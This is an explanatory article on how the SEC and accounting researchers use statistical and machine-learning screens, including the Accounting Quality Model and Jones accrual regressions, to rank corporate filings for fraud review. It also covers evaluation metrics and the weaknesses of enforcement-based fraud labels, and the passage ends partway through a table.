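# Machine learning fraud screens and regulators' quantitative surveillance of corporate filings

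## What a fraud screen does and what it reads

A fraud screen is a statistical model that scores companies from the financial reports they file, so that a regulator with few staff can read the most suspicious reports first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described one such model in 2012, and accounting researchers have built others, usually by training software on frauds the SEC had already caught. A screen ranks companies but does not prove that anyone lied, and people decide what to do with the ranking. Fraud screens are also relevant to the newer problem of how a small staff might watch very many companies in which AI systems make the operating decisions, since the staff would again depend largely on what the companies report.

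### Filings and their readers

A company with publicly traded securities must file reports with the SEC several times a year. Its annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited financial statements and a description of the business. Quarterly reports on Form 10-Q contain unaudited figures for the first three quarters, and companies disclose major events in current reports as they happen. Companies file further documents when they sell new securities, merge or ask shareholders to vote.

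In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs a year with one half-yearly report, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) explains. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) gives early 2027 as the timing for final rules. If the rules are adopted, a screen that compares one quarter with the next would have less data on any company that chose to report half-yearly.

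All of these documents arrive through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, which processes about 4,700 filings a day according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. That figure overstates the number of company reports because investment funds and individuals also file through EDGAR. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) counted more than 7,400 reporting companies and just under 300 staff, mostly accountants and lawyers, to review their disclosures. If every company filed on the ordinary schedule, the staff would receive nearly 30,000 annual and quarterly reports a year, or about a hundred per employee.

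These reviewers work in the Division of Corporation Finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires them to review every company at least once every three years. They completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, or about 3,350 a year, which covers fewer than half the companies. The staff considered a company's entire disclosure, rather than just its financial statements and supporting information, only in limited cases. The division counts the three years in whole government fiscal years, so a company reviewed at the start of one year could wait almost four years for its next required review.

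Staff can review a company sooner if they think it is risky. The law lists factors for them to weigh, including a recent restatement of results, a volatile share price and the company's size. In practice, they rely heavily on experience. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that only one of the division's nine industry offices consistently recorded why it had picked companies for extra review, and that the written guidance, in draft since 2017, covered only company size. A model that scores every company by the same rule would make the choice consistent, even if the rule were flawed.

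Corporation Finance tries to improve disclosure, while the Division of Enforcement investigates suspected violations and brings cases. A separate group of economists, now called the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis, builds models for both. In the speech *Risk Modeling at the SEC*, Lewis (2012), then the group's head, expected Corporation Finance to use the models' scores when reviewing filings, Enforcement to use them to focus investigations, and staff across the agency to check them against claims from tipsters.

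### Profit that has not yet arrived as cash

Many screens start from the gap between a company's profit and its cash. Suppose a manufacturer's financial year ends on 31 December. In December it delivers machines sold for $10 million, which the customer will pay for in March. It spent $6 million in cash that year to make them. The company records the sale on delivery, so it reports a profit of $4 million for a year in which its bank balance fell by $6 million. The $10 million difference is its accruals, the part of profit that cash movements in the period do not explain. When the customer pays in March, the new year gains $10 million of cash and no profit, and the accrual reverses.

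Nothing in that example is improper. The company has to use judgement, though, to estimate how much its customers will never pay. If it expects to lose 5 per cent of the $10 million, it takes $500,000 off profit; at 2 per cent, it takes off $200,000. The lower estimate makes profit $300,000 higher without changing cash. Accountants call accruals of this kind discretionary. Filings do not list them separately, so modellers estimate them, typically by predicting the accruals that a company's circumstances would explain and treating the rest as discretionary.

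A manager with reasonable grounds for the 2 per cent figure has followed generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the American accounting rules, even if she preferred that figure because it made the year's results look better. Her accounting is aggressive but legal. If a clerk mistakenly records a January delivery in December, and the amount is large enough to matter to investors, the accounts contain a misstatement even though nobody meant to deceive. If managers book the sale knowing that the machines have not left the factory, they have committed fraud.

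All of these can push up the same line in the accounts. Lewis noted that "earnings management", the usual term for influencing reported profit, covers permitted choices as well as fraudulent ones, and he denied that the SEC had built a model that could "detect fraud". CFA Institute (2013), the investment professionals' association, added that companies can have legitimate reasons for large accruals, which makes methods based on them prone to false positives. A young company that sells on credit and doubles its sales every year will look odd on this measure every year. One useful check is to compare the revenue a company has booked with the cash it later collects. A December sale still unpaid the following December deserves closer scrutiny than one paid in March.

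### From score to outcome

A model scores each firm-year, meaning one company in one financial year. A program ranks the scores from highest to lowest, and staff read the companies' filings from the top down, as far as time allows. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes how reviewers send a company questions in a comment letter. The company can respond by explaining or by amending its filing, and an explanation alone often settles the point. The Journal of Accountancy reported Lewis as saying that a deviation might lead to nothing more than such a letter. Reviewers can refer a more serious suspicion to Enforcement, whose investigators need documents and witnesses. The outcome, whether a closed file, corrected accounts or a charge, can then serve as a label for training the next version of the model.

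Bauguess (2017), speaking as the SEC's acting chief economist in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*, ruled out a model's prediction as the sole basis for an enforcement action. Despite advances in AI, that position had not changed nine years later, when Atkins (2026) said in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that an algorithm may find an anomaly but "does not weigh credibility or assess intent".

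The labels used to train a fraud screen are its weak point because they are incomplete. An online shop can record every purchase its customers make, so a model that recommends products learns from complete results. With fraud, Bauguess observed, "You don't see it until it's found." A firm-year without a fraud label may be free of fraud, or it may contain fraud that the SEC missed.

Some models avoid this difficulty by using no labels. They compare each company with its peers and score it by how far it departs from what those peers would predict. The SEC's Accounting Quality Model, which ranks companies by unusual discretionary accruals, works this way. Such a model can detect a kind of manipulation that no one has caught before, but it will also flag honest companies that are unusual. Other models are trained on known frauds and give high scores to companies whose figures resemble those of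 past offenders. They target fraud directly, but their labels omit any fraud that past investigators overlooked.

Two sets of algorithms can work in sequence. Bauguess described a system for investment advisers in which the first set flagged unusual reporting and the second, trained on the results of past examinations, predicted which advisers posed a risk. In tests on past data, the system was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to Enforcement. Bauguess warned that innocent conduct often explained a high score.

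### Training a model and testing it

The simplest widely used trained screen is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as the growth in unpaid customer bills, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of fraud. The computer picks the weights that make the fraud labels in the training data most likely. The F-Score, a seven-variable model of this type that Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011, was the standard in accounting research before researchers adopted more elaborate methods.

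A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training data and then fail on new companies, so researchers judge it on data kept out of training. For fraud, the test data must come from later years than the training data. Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) tested a machine-learning screen this way in *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, and Walker (2021) describes the steps in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*. Bao and colleagues trained a first model on the years 1991 to 2001, used it to score every company for 2003, and repeated the exercise for each test year up to 2008. They left a gap between the training and test years because years can pass between a false report and the SEC's public notice of it. A regulator scoring companies in 2003 would not yet have known about many of the frauds of 2002, so a fair test must not use those frauds to train the model.

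Frauds are also rare in such data. Walker counted as fraud any firm-year covered by an SEC accounting enforcement notice and found 964 among 146,045, about 0.7 per cent. A model that called every company honest would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but detect no fraud, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of a screen.

Two more useful measures are precision, the share of flagged firm-years that are frauds, and recall, the share of all frauds that the screen flags. If 10,000 firm-years include 70 frauds, and staff read the 100 highest scores and find 7 of the frauds, precision is 7 per cent and recall is 10 per cent. That precision is ten times the rate expected from picking at random, but 93 of the 100 flagged firm-years were still false alarms, which took staff time and perhaps caused the companies some trouble.

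Unlike both proportions, the AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on how far down the list staff read. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen non-fraud, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Its drawback for a regulator is that it gives equal weight to every part of the list, including the thousands of companies that staff will never reach. In a market of 7,400 companies, an AUC of 0.75 means that, on average, more than 1,800 honest companies rank above each fraud.

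Bao and colleagues therefore also used a measure borrowed from the study of ranked lists, NDCG@k (normalized discounted cumulative gain at position k). Their performance figures later needed correction, but the argument for the measure does not rest on them. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection*, they reason that even the best model will produce far more false alarms than frauds, so a regulator can investigate only the names at the very top. They set k at 1 per cent of the companies in a year. The calculation starts from a sum over the first k places:

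DCG@k = sum of (2^rel − 1) / log2(rank + 1)

Here rel is 1 for a fraud and 0 for any other company, so only frauds add to the sum, each by 1 divided by log2(rank + 1). A fraud in first place adds 1, in second place 0.63, in third 0.50 and in fourth 0.43. NDCG@k is the sum divided by the largest value that any ordering of the same companies could reach, and it runs from 0 to 1.

An example with ten companies shows how far the measures can disagree. Two of the companies are frauds, and the staff have time to read two sets of accounts. Screen A ranks the frauds third and fourth, while Screen B ranks one first and the other last.

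The AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one fraud and one honest company, in which the fraud ranks higher. Two frauds and eight honest companies make 16 pairs. Under Screen A, both frauds rank above six honest companies, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. Under Screen B, one fraud ranks above all eight honest companies and the other ranks below them, so the AUC is 8/16, or 0.50, no better than chance. But staff who read the top two files find no fraud with Screen A, and with Screen B they find one in the first file. The best possible DCG@2, with frauds in both places, is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@2 is 0 for Screen A and 1/1.63 = 0.61 for Screen B.

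| | Screen A (frauds 3rd and 4th) | Screen B (frauds 1st and 10th) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Precision in the top two | 0% | 50% |
| Recall in the top two | 0% | 50% |
| NDCG@2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Precision in the top four | 50% | 25% |
| Recall in the top four | 100% | 50% |
| NDCG@4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The lower rows show how NDCG@k can mislead. If the staff can read four sets of accounts, Screen A finds both frauds and Screen B finds only one, but NDCG@4 is still higher for Screen B because the formula gives so much weight to first place. An office that will read all k files anyway has little reason to care about their order, so precision and recall at k are clearer guides for it.

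## Scoring companies without known frauds: the SEC's Accounting Quality Model

The SEC's Accounting Quality Model (AQM) did not need known frauds because it ranked companies by how unusual their discretionary accruals were. When Lewis described it in December 2012, he said he couldn't "give away the store", and he did not publish the weights or the full list of variables. Boyle, Boyle and Carpenter (2014) explain in *The SEC's Renewed Focus on Accounting Fraud* that secrecy kept the model useful for surveillance. An outsider can still rebuild most of the method because Lewis started from a regression that accounting researchers had used for two decades.

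### The Jones regression

Jennifer Jones devised the regression to study companies that had a reason to look poor. The US International Trade Commission was investigating whether their industries needed relief from imports, and weak profits would help their case. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, found that managers used accruals to lower reported profit in the year the Commission completed its investigation. To show this, she needed an estimate of what accruals would have been if nobody had interfered with them. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

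TA/A = α1 × (1/A) + α2 × (ΔREV/A) + α3 × (PPE/A) + ε

TA is the company's total accruals for the year, and A is its total assets at the end of the previous year. ΔREV is the change in revenue from the previous year, and PPE is the original cost of the company's property, plant and equipment. Dividing everything by A makes companies of different sizes comparable. The weights α1, α2 and α3 are the ones that bring the predictions closest to the accruals companies actually reported.

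Each term stands for an ordinary reason to have accruals. A company that sells more is usually owed more by its customers and holds more inventory, so accruals tend to rise with revenue. Plant and equipment lose value every year, and this depreciation lowers profit although no cash leaves the company, so α3 is normally negative. The term with 1/A allows for a fixed amount of accruals that does not grow with the company. Researchers treat the residual, ε, as the discretionary part.

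This method's weakness is that the residual contains everything the formula leaves out. A strike at a supplier, a large order in the last week of December and an invented sale all end up in the same number. Jones could accept this because she was studying a group of companies at a known time, and chance departures in individual companies tend to cancel out in a group average. The SEC wanted to pick out single companies, so it could not rely on this averaging.

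A second problem with revenue is that managers can manipulate it directly. Suppose a manager at a company with $200 million of assets books $10 million of fictitious credit sales. Total accruals and revenue both rise by 5 per cent of assets. If α2 is 0.10, the fictitious revenue raises predicted accruals by 0.5 per cent of assets, so the residual rises by only 4.5 per cent.

To fix this, Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney proposed the modified Jones model in 1995. It subtracts the change in unpaid customer bills from the change in revenue before making the prediction. The fictitious sale then cancels out of the prediction, and the full 5 per cent appears in the residual. However, every legitimate increase in credit sales also looks suspicious.

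### One company worked through

Take a machine maker that began the year with assets of $200 million. It reported a profit of $12 million, but its operations brought in only $2 million of cash, so its accruals were $10 million. The balance sheet gives the same answer by another route, which researchers used in the early studies. Current assets, meaning cash and whatever the company expects to turn into cash within a year, rose by $17 million even though cash itself fell by $3 million. Current liabilities rose by $4 million, of which $2 million was short-term borrowing. Depreciation was $8 million. In millions of dollars:

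Accruals = 17 − (−3) − 4 + 2 − 8 = 10

The formula removes cash and short-term borrowing because neither is an accrual. Total accruals therefore come to 10/200, or 5.0 per cent of assets.

Now for the prediction. Revenue grew by $20 million, and the plant and equipment originally cost $120 million. Suppose that a regression on forty companies in the industry gave weights of 0.4, 0.10 and −0.06. The machine maker's expected accruals are then:

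0.4 × (1/200) + 0.10 × (20/200) − 0.06 × (120/200) = 0.002 + 0.010 − 0.036 = −0.024

A typical company with these characteristics would have accruals of minus 2.4 per cent of assets. The machine maker's are plus 5.0 per cent, so the Jones estimate of its discretionary accruals is 7.4 per cent of assets, or $14.8 million. If the estimate were right, the company would have lost $2.8 million without management's favourable judgements.

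Revenue grew by $20 million, and unpaid customer bills rose by $14 million. The modified model uses the same weights but counts only the other $6 million towards the prediction, which falls to minus 3.1 per cent. Discretionary accruals therefore rise to 8.1 per cent. Neither figure proves that the company was dishonest, since one large December order on credit could produce both.

### What the SEC changed

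Lewis acknowledged that researchers doubted whether the standard models could reliably identify earnings management. His staff's answer was to stop treating discretion as a leftover. They put variables associated with discretion into the regression itself, alongside those that explain normal accruals, and estimated all the weights together. Lewis gave no equation, but his description amounts to:

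TA/A = normal factors + risk indicators + risk inducers + ε

Each group contains several variables, and each variable has its own weight.

Risk indicators are signs directly associated with earnings management. One is a combination of accounting policies that raise profit in the published accounts and tax choices that keep taxable income low. Another is a high proportion of off-balance-sheet transactions, which keep assets or debts out of the main accounts. Lewis acknowledged that most companies use these for legitimate reasons, but said many of the largest accounting scandals had used them to hide poor performance. Changes of auditor and late results also count, because they may reflect a dispute with the auditor. In an interview summarised by Boyle and colleagues, Lewis added that a company may be smoothing its profit if it records large losses on unpaid bills in good years and small ones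 in bad years.

Risk inducers are reasons to manipulate earnings, such as losing market share or earning less than competitors. Lewis thought managers who expected a problem to pass might be especially tempted, because they could raise this year's profit at the expense of a later year's and hope nobody noticed.

The machine maker has several of these risk factors. It changed its auditor, its published profit is well above its taxable income, its competitors are growing faster, and it earns 6 per cent on its assets where the industry earns 9. Suppose the regression attributes 1.5 per cent of assets to the gap between published and taxable profit, 1.2 per cent to the change of auditor, 1.2 per cent to the lost market share and 0.9 per cent to the weak profitability, a total of 4.8 per cent. If the weights on the normal factors stay as they were (in practice they would move a little), the risk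 factors explain 4.8 per cent of assets out of the old residual of 7.4 per cent, leaving 2.6 per cent unexplained.

The table sets the machine maker beside four of its peers. All figures are invented, and are percentages of assets.

| Company | Total accruals | Predicted normal accruals | Jones residual | Part explained by risk factors | Rank by residual | Rank by risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
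| Machine maker | 5.0 | −2.4 | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Young company, growing fast | 8.0 | −1.0 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Peer C | −1.9 | −3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Peer D | −3.8 | −3.5 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Peer E | −7.2 | −3.2 | −4.0 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |

The young company ranks first on the Jones residual because it has been selling heavily on credit, but it drops to fourth when only the risk factors count, because it shows few of them. The SEC's design could reduce false positives in this way. But if the young company were inventing its sales without changing its auditor or losing market share, the same design would have moved a fraud down the list. Lewis said only that staff calculated discretionary accruals "from the model estimates", so it is unclear whether they included the unexplained part. Including it would keep some chance of catching a new kind of manipulation, but would also keep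 more of the false alarms.

Peer E also matters because its accruals are unusually low. A company can understate profit in a good year to hold some in reserve for a bad one. Boyle and colleagues note that the Jones models detect both unusually high and unusually low accruals, and they advised auditors to test for both. Peer E comes last when companies are sorted from the highest score to the lowest, but it would come third if staff ignored the sign and sorted by the size of the residual.

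The design also requires someone to decide which variables represent discretion. Lewis said that staff experience and the research literature should guide the choice, but the literature sometimes differs from the SEC's approach. Keith Jones, Krishnan and Melendrez (2007) review versions of the Jones model that include a company's return on assets as a control for normal accruals. The argument is that companies with unusual results have unusual accruals anyway. Lewis instead put weak relative profit on the discretionary side, among the inducers. The regression can show that struggling companies have higher accruals, but not whether their managers are stretching the figures or their customers are paying late.

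### Industry peers and tagged data

Jones fitted her regression to each company's own past data. This needs a long history, so when Dechow and colleagues compared models of this type in 1995, they required at least ten earlier years for each company. The method also works badly if a company has been manipulating its accounts for years, because the manipulated figures become part of the baseline.

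Later researchers mostly compared companies with others in their industry in the same year. Jones and colleagues ran a separate regression for each industry and year, and required at least ten companies in each. The AQM used filings from all companies and allowed for differences between industries. A two-year-old company could therefore have a score, and a recession that slowed payments across an industry wouldn't make every company in it look suspicious. But if a whole industry adopts a bad practice, the practice looks normal and no company stands out. Lewis recognised that shared accounting habits might reflect the nature of an industry or simply similar choices by its companies. Researchers tend to leave out banks and insurers, because their filings lack the items needed to calculate accruals this way.

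In an earlier speech, *Risk Assessment at the U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission*, Lewis (2012) described two uses for comparing companies with their peers. Staff can check how a company that is suddenly in the news compares with others in the same business, or, when no company is in the news, ask for a ranked list of outliers. The AQM could serve both purposes. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC's renewed focus on accounting fraud* (2015) adds that the model's output included the factors that had made a company an outlier, so a reviewer would know where in the filing to start reading.

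XBRL, a format in which companies attach a standard machine-readable tag to each figure, makes this practical because no one has to find each company's revenue in a long document and type it into a spreadsheet. The SEC began phasing in XBRL in 2009. By April 2013, Lewis was describing the AQM as fully automated. In an interview that Boyle and colleagues quote, he said that the system took in a filing on the day it arrived and that staff could read a report on the company within 24 hours of the filing's appearance on EDGAR.

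Tagged data was especially useful for screening small companies. Lewis said in FEI Daily's *The Future of Financial Reporting Part 2* that he thought the AQM would work best on companies that few people followed, and he objected to a bill in Congress that would have exempted smaller companies from tagging. Mark Flannery, who succeeded him as chief economist in September 2014, said in FEI Daily's *DERA, CIRA, and XBRL at the SEC* (2015) that XBRL had increased by about a third the number of companies whose financial statements the SEC could publish as data. Most of the added companies were small ones that commercial databases left out.

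The tags were also least reliable there. A company can create its own tag if it thinks no standard one fits, which makes the figure hard to compare with other companies' figures. Flannery said that such tags were especially common among smaller companies new to the system. In an interview quoted by the XBRL blogger Charlie (2013) in *SEC's Window to Figure out How to Tag Data has Shut*, Lewis warned that a tagging mistake would change a company's score and might get it pulled up for review, "correctly so" in his view. That makes sense for an office whose job is to improve filings, but for an investigator looking for fraud, a company flagged because of a tagging mistake is a false alarm.

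### How well it worked

There appears to be no published accuracy figure for the AQM. Lewis said his staff had run the usual academic test of how well a model predicts the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), its notices of accounting enforcement actions. He said they "replicated those results", but not which results, how many of the companies in the notices had scored high, or how many others had scored just as high. In May 2015, a year after leaving the SEC, he told an audience in Frankfurt that automatic screening "already works pretty well", according to *RoboCop* (Werner 2015), again with no figure.

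DataTracks' *The SEC's Accounting Quality Model and Your XBRL Filing*, a sponsored article by a company that prepares XBRL filings, credits the model with at least seven SEC fraud actions but names none and cites no source. It is hard to give this claim much weight. Perkins Coie's *Danger, Will Robinson?* (2014) reports that Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's head of Enforcement, said in June 2014 that the model was still a prototype. The SEC's accounting fraud task force, one of the first groups to use the model, had brought no fraud case of its own since its creation eleven months earlier.

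Lewis did discuss false positives. He believed that the AQM could limit them, and that quantitative models would be a powerful tool if the number of false alarms stayed "manageable". Six months earlier he had said that missing a high-risk company could have more serious consequences than reviewing a low-risk one. Both statements are reasonable, but Lewis didn't publish the error rates a regulator would need to act on them.

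The closest public evidence, on the Jones-type models that the AQM extended, is discouraging. Jones and colleagues studied 118 companies that the SEC had charged with fraud committed between 1988 and 2001, including Enron, Tyco and Xerox, covering 188 fraudulent firm-years. Every company had overstated its profit, so its discretionary accruals should have been positive. Under the original Jones model they were negative in about 27 per cent of the cases. Under a version that matched each company with another of similar profitability, the share was 39 per cent. A screen that ranked companies from highest score to lowest would have put those frauds in the lower half of the list.

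They then tested whether each measure was associated with fraud after controlling for company size, cash flow, profitability, debt and type of auditor. Total accruals were, but the discretionary accruals from the Jones models were not. The step meant to isolate manipulation had therefore removed information that was useful for this purpose. Among companies that later corrected their accounts, however, the same measures were associated with the size of the fraud.

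One measure that did add something is how well a company's short-term accruals match its cash flows in the previous, current and next years. But a regulator that wants a score within 24 hours of a filing can't use this version, because next year's cash flows won't be available until a year later.

The AQM may have worked despite these results, because its risk factors might have supplied what the Jones models lacked. There is some evidence for one factor, a change of auditor. According to Boyle and colleagues, a 2010 study by COSO, a private-sector body that publishes guidance on fraud and internal control, found that 26 per cent of companies that committed fraud changed auditors, against 12 per cent of others. But at the rate used earlier, 70 frauds in 10,000 firm-years, about 18 of the frauds and 1,190 of the honest firm-years would come with a change of auditor, so staff who read all of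 those files would find a fraud in about one in 67. Several weak signs together can identify fraud much better than one, especially if they are independent of each other, but without a published test nobody outside the SEC knows how much better the AQM did.

Fast growth was another unsolved problem. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh (2017), in *The Effects of Firm Growth and Model Specification Choices*, showed that Jones-type models on quarterly data do not adequately allow for the accruals that growth naturally produces. The relation between growth and accruals is not linear, so a single weight on revenue can't capture it, and the models can misjudge companies like the young one in the table. Researchers are still working on how to estimate discretionary accruals. Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals*, propose a method that combines prior information with a company's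 earnings and cash flows, and relate it to several extensions of the Jones model.

### From "RoboCop" to CIRA

In February 2013 the Financial Times reported that the SEC would "roll out 'Robocop' against fraud", and expected this within the year. The nickname stuck, although Lewis had deliberately called his system an accounting *quality* model rather than an accounting fraud model. By the autumn of 2014 some teams that review company filings were trying out the model, but the SEC had set no release date and was still working to make it easier to use. The software could therefore produce its 24-hour score well before most reviewers used it routinely.

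Flannery disliked the nickname because it implied that a machine did the policing. He said expert staff could not tell whether an apparent anomaly indicated a problem until they had looked at the company's overall situation.

By February 2015 the SEC had absorbed the model into a broader system called Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA). Ceresney (2016), in *Directors Forum 2016 Keynote Address*, said the AQM was one of the first tools for analysing listed companies that the SEC had built entirely in house, and that it had evolved into CIRA. Flannery called CIRA the AQM "on steroids". CIRA had about 100 metrics, including the AQM's accruals measure, stock returns, standard financial ratios and information about boards. One metric compared the growth of a company's inventory with its sales, because goods that pile up unsold may be overvalued.

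In mid-2015 most of CIRA's data still came from commercial databases rather than XBRL, though Flannery expected that to change. The larger difference was that the AQM combined its factors into one score, using weights estimated by regression, while CIRA let staff choose which metrics to compare, set their own cut-offs, and list the companies that met them.

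## Deciding which companies count as frauds

Unlike the AQM, a trained model needs a list of past frauds, and it will reproduce any errors in that list. No complete list exists. Yust observes in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* that companies rarely admit to fraud and that trials almost never prove it. Researchers instead use public events that often follow a fraud: an AAER from the SEC, a restatement (the company's corrected accounts), or a class action (a joint lawsuit by shareholders over their losses).

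### Restatements, lawsuits and enforcement notices

Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, looked for omissions in four popular databases of financial misconduct. They compared each database with histories they had compiled by hand for all 1,099 cases in which the SEC took action over financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2011.

| Database | What it lists | Events with no fraud charge from the SEC or Justice Department | Relevant events missing | Average delay after the misconduct became public |
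|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | Restatements, 1997–2006 | 89% | 62% | 187 days |
| Audit Analytics | Restatements since 2000 | 98% | 80% | 242 days |
| Securities Class Action Clearinghouse | Shareholder lawsuits since 1996 | 90% | 17% | 150 days |
| AAERs | SEC enforcement notices since 1982 | 46% | 50% | 1,017 days |

These figures come from a draft. *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) gives only ranges for the final version, which used 1,243 cases. The databases missed 13 to 61 per cent of the events they were meant to record, and even in the best of them only 42.6 per cent of events were related to fraud.

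Most restatements do not involve fraud. A company that has misapplied an accounting rule must correct its figures whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Yust and his co-authors found that many restatements marked as fraudulent by Audit Analytics involved no credible allegation of fraud, and that many frauds in their own sample never led to a restatement.

Lawyers have little reason to sue if they expect to recover less than the case will cost, so a fraud at a small company may never reach court. Judges dismiss many suits, and some suits have nothing to do with accounting. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. But lawsuits also pick up some frauds that the SEC did not pursue. Yust gives the example of Lehman Brothers, whose "Repo 105" transactions made its debts look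 smaller before it failed in 2008. The table also makes lawsuits look slightly worse than they are, because most of them allege fraud even when no government agency does.

### How a fraud becomes an AAER

Researchers usually identify frauds from the SEC's *Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases* (AAERs). When SEC investigators have enough evidence, the agency either sues in federal court or opens an administrative proceeding, and it publishes a release in either case. The accused typically settle without admitting or denying the allegations. Since 1982, the SEC has given some of these releases an additional AAER number to help readers find the ones that involve accountants. The SEC says its AAER index is not a complete list.

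The AAER list identifies more of the companies than the table suggests, because one case usually produces several releases and a single AAER is enough to label the company. Karpoff and colleagues found at least one AAER for 939 of their 1,099 cases. They also found 722 AAERs that involved no charge of financial misrepresentation, most of them about investment funds. A careful researcher would remove these, but even the remaining AAERs do not necessarily allege intent. Bao and colleagues described their model on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as predicting fraud, but their labels were "detected material accounting misstatements".

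The software company Computer Associates shows how long the process can take. It misreported more than $500 million of revenue between 1998 and 2000, partly by keeping its quarters open after they should have ended. The New York Times exposed this on 29 April 2001, and the SEC soon began an investigation. Shareholders sued in February 2002. The first AAER came on 22 January 2004, 998 days after the article. A model trained on AAERs at the end of 2003 would therefore have treated the company's accounts for 1998 to 2000 as honest.

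This delay was typical. The table shows an average of 1,017 days, counted from when the misconduct becomes public. Bao and colleagues cited research that put the time from a fraud to its first disclosure at about two years, so the two delays together come to a little under five years. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, notes that an earlier draft of their paper gave an average of five years between a fraud and its AAER. He argues that the gap between training and test years should therefore have been five years instead of two. The delay is also central to the dispute over how Bao and colleagues recoded frauds that lasted several years.

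The SEC does not have the budget to pursue every plausible fraud, so it has to choose. Karpoff and colleagues cite evidence that a company's distance from an SEC office and the career interests of the agency's lawyers influence which cases attract attention. *The road not taken*, a comparison of AAERs with shareholder lawsuits, cites further studies that found geographic and political biases.

Enron may be the most surprising omission. Gow found no AAER against the company itself, perhaps because it went bankrupt soon after its fraud came to light. The one Enron-related AAER in the Bao data concerns Citigroup, which had helped Enron report borrowed money as cash from its operations. A training set that followed AAERs strictly would therefore label Enron's accounts as honest. Researchers can disagree even about this best-known case, since Jones and colleagues had counted Enron among the companies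 the SEC charged.

### Why the leading study stopped in 2008

Bao and colleagues wrote that they ended their sample in 2008 because regulators had reduced their enforcement of accounting fraud from about 2009. Many later frauds might have gone undetected, and a model trained on those years would have learned to classify the companies as honest. Gow was more critical, concluding that if AAERs become too hard to predict after 2008, a model built to predict them is of no use to anyone screening companies today.

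The decline may have started earlier. Donelson, Kartapanis and colleagues date it from 2005 in the published paper that Yust summarised. In *Financial misstatement detection*, Zavitsanos, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2021) labelled the same set of roughly 2,900 annual reports a year in two ways, by AAER and by restatement. Between 2002 and 2008, AAER labels fell from 57 to 17 a year, while restatement labels rose from 55 to 67. Fraud may have become rarer, but these companies corrected their accounts at least as often as before.

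AAER labels have recently become even scarcer. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counts 10 accounting and auditing actions begun in 2025, 68 per cent fewer than in 2024 and a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Four of them came in the eight months after Paul Atkins took over as SEC chair. A model retrained on such years would underestimate how common fraud is, because the number of labels fell with a change in enforcement policy and not with a decline in fraud.

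### How much fraud stays hidden

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate the share of fraud that goes undetected. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients, and all of them had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to examine these companies' books closely, as did journalists and investors hoping to profit from another scandal.

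The method needs two assumptions. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients must have been as likely to commit fraud as other companies. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny must have exposed every fraud among them. Then:

Share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

If 2 per cent of other companies and 6 per cent of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, ordinary scrutiny must have been catching one fraud in three.

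The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The share detected was 0.52 when they measured misconduct by AAERs, 0.47 by shareholder lawsuits, 0.34 by restatements and 0.29 by frauds that auditors had exposed. Their best estimate, 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), pools the last two because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct. About 3.4 per cent of large companies a year were later caught in alleged securities fraud, so they concluded that about 10 per cent were committing it.

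The first assumption is well supported. Andersen's clients had looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct before the collapse, and the difference between the groups disappeared again in 2004 to 2006. The second is too generous, since some frauds probably escaped detection even under this scrutiny, which would make the true detection rate even lower. The estimate for AAERs has the weakest statistical support. If ordinary scrutiny had caught every fraud, chance alone would have produced a gap as large as the one observed about 7 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent or less for each of the other three measures. All of these figures are for alleged fraud in the years around Enron, before the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms had taken full effect, and the rate today could be quite different.

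### What hidden fraud does to a model

In the earlier example, 70 of 10,000 firm-years are known frauds. If investigators catch one fraud in three, another 140 are undetected. The table shows two hypothetical screens that each flag 100 firm-years.

| Firm-years | Number | Label | Flagged by Screen C | Flagged by Screen D | How a test counts the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected fraud | 70 | Fraud | 7 | 7 | Correct |
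| Undetected fraud | 140 | Clean | 14 | 1 | False alarm |
| Honest | 9,790 | Clean | 79 | 92 | False alarm |

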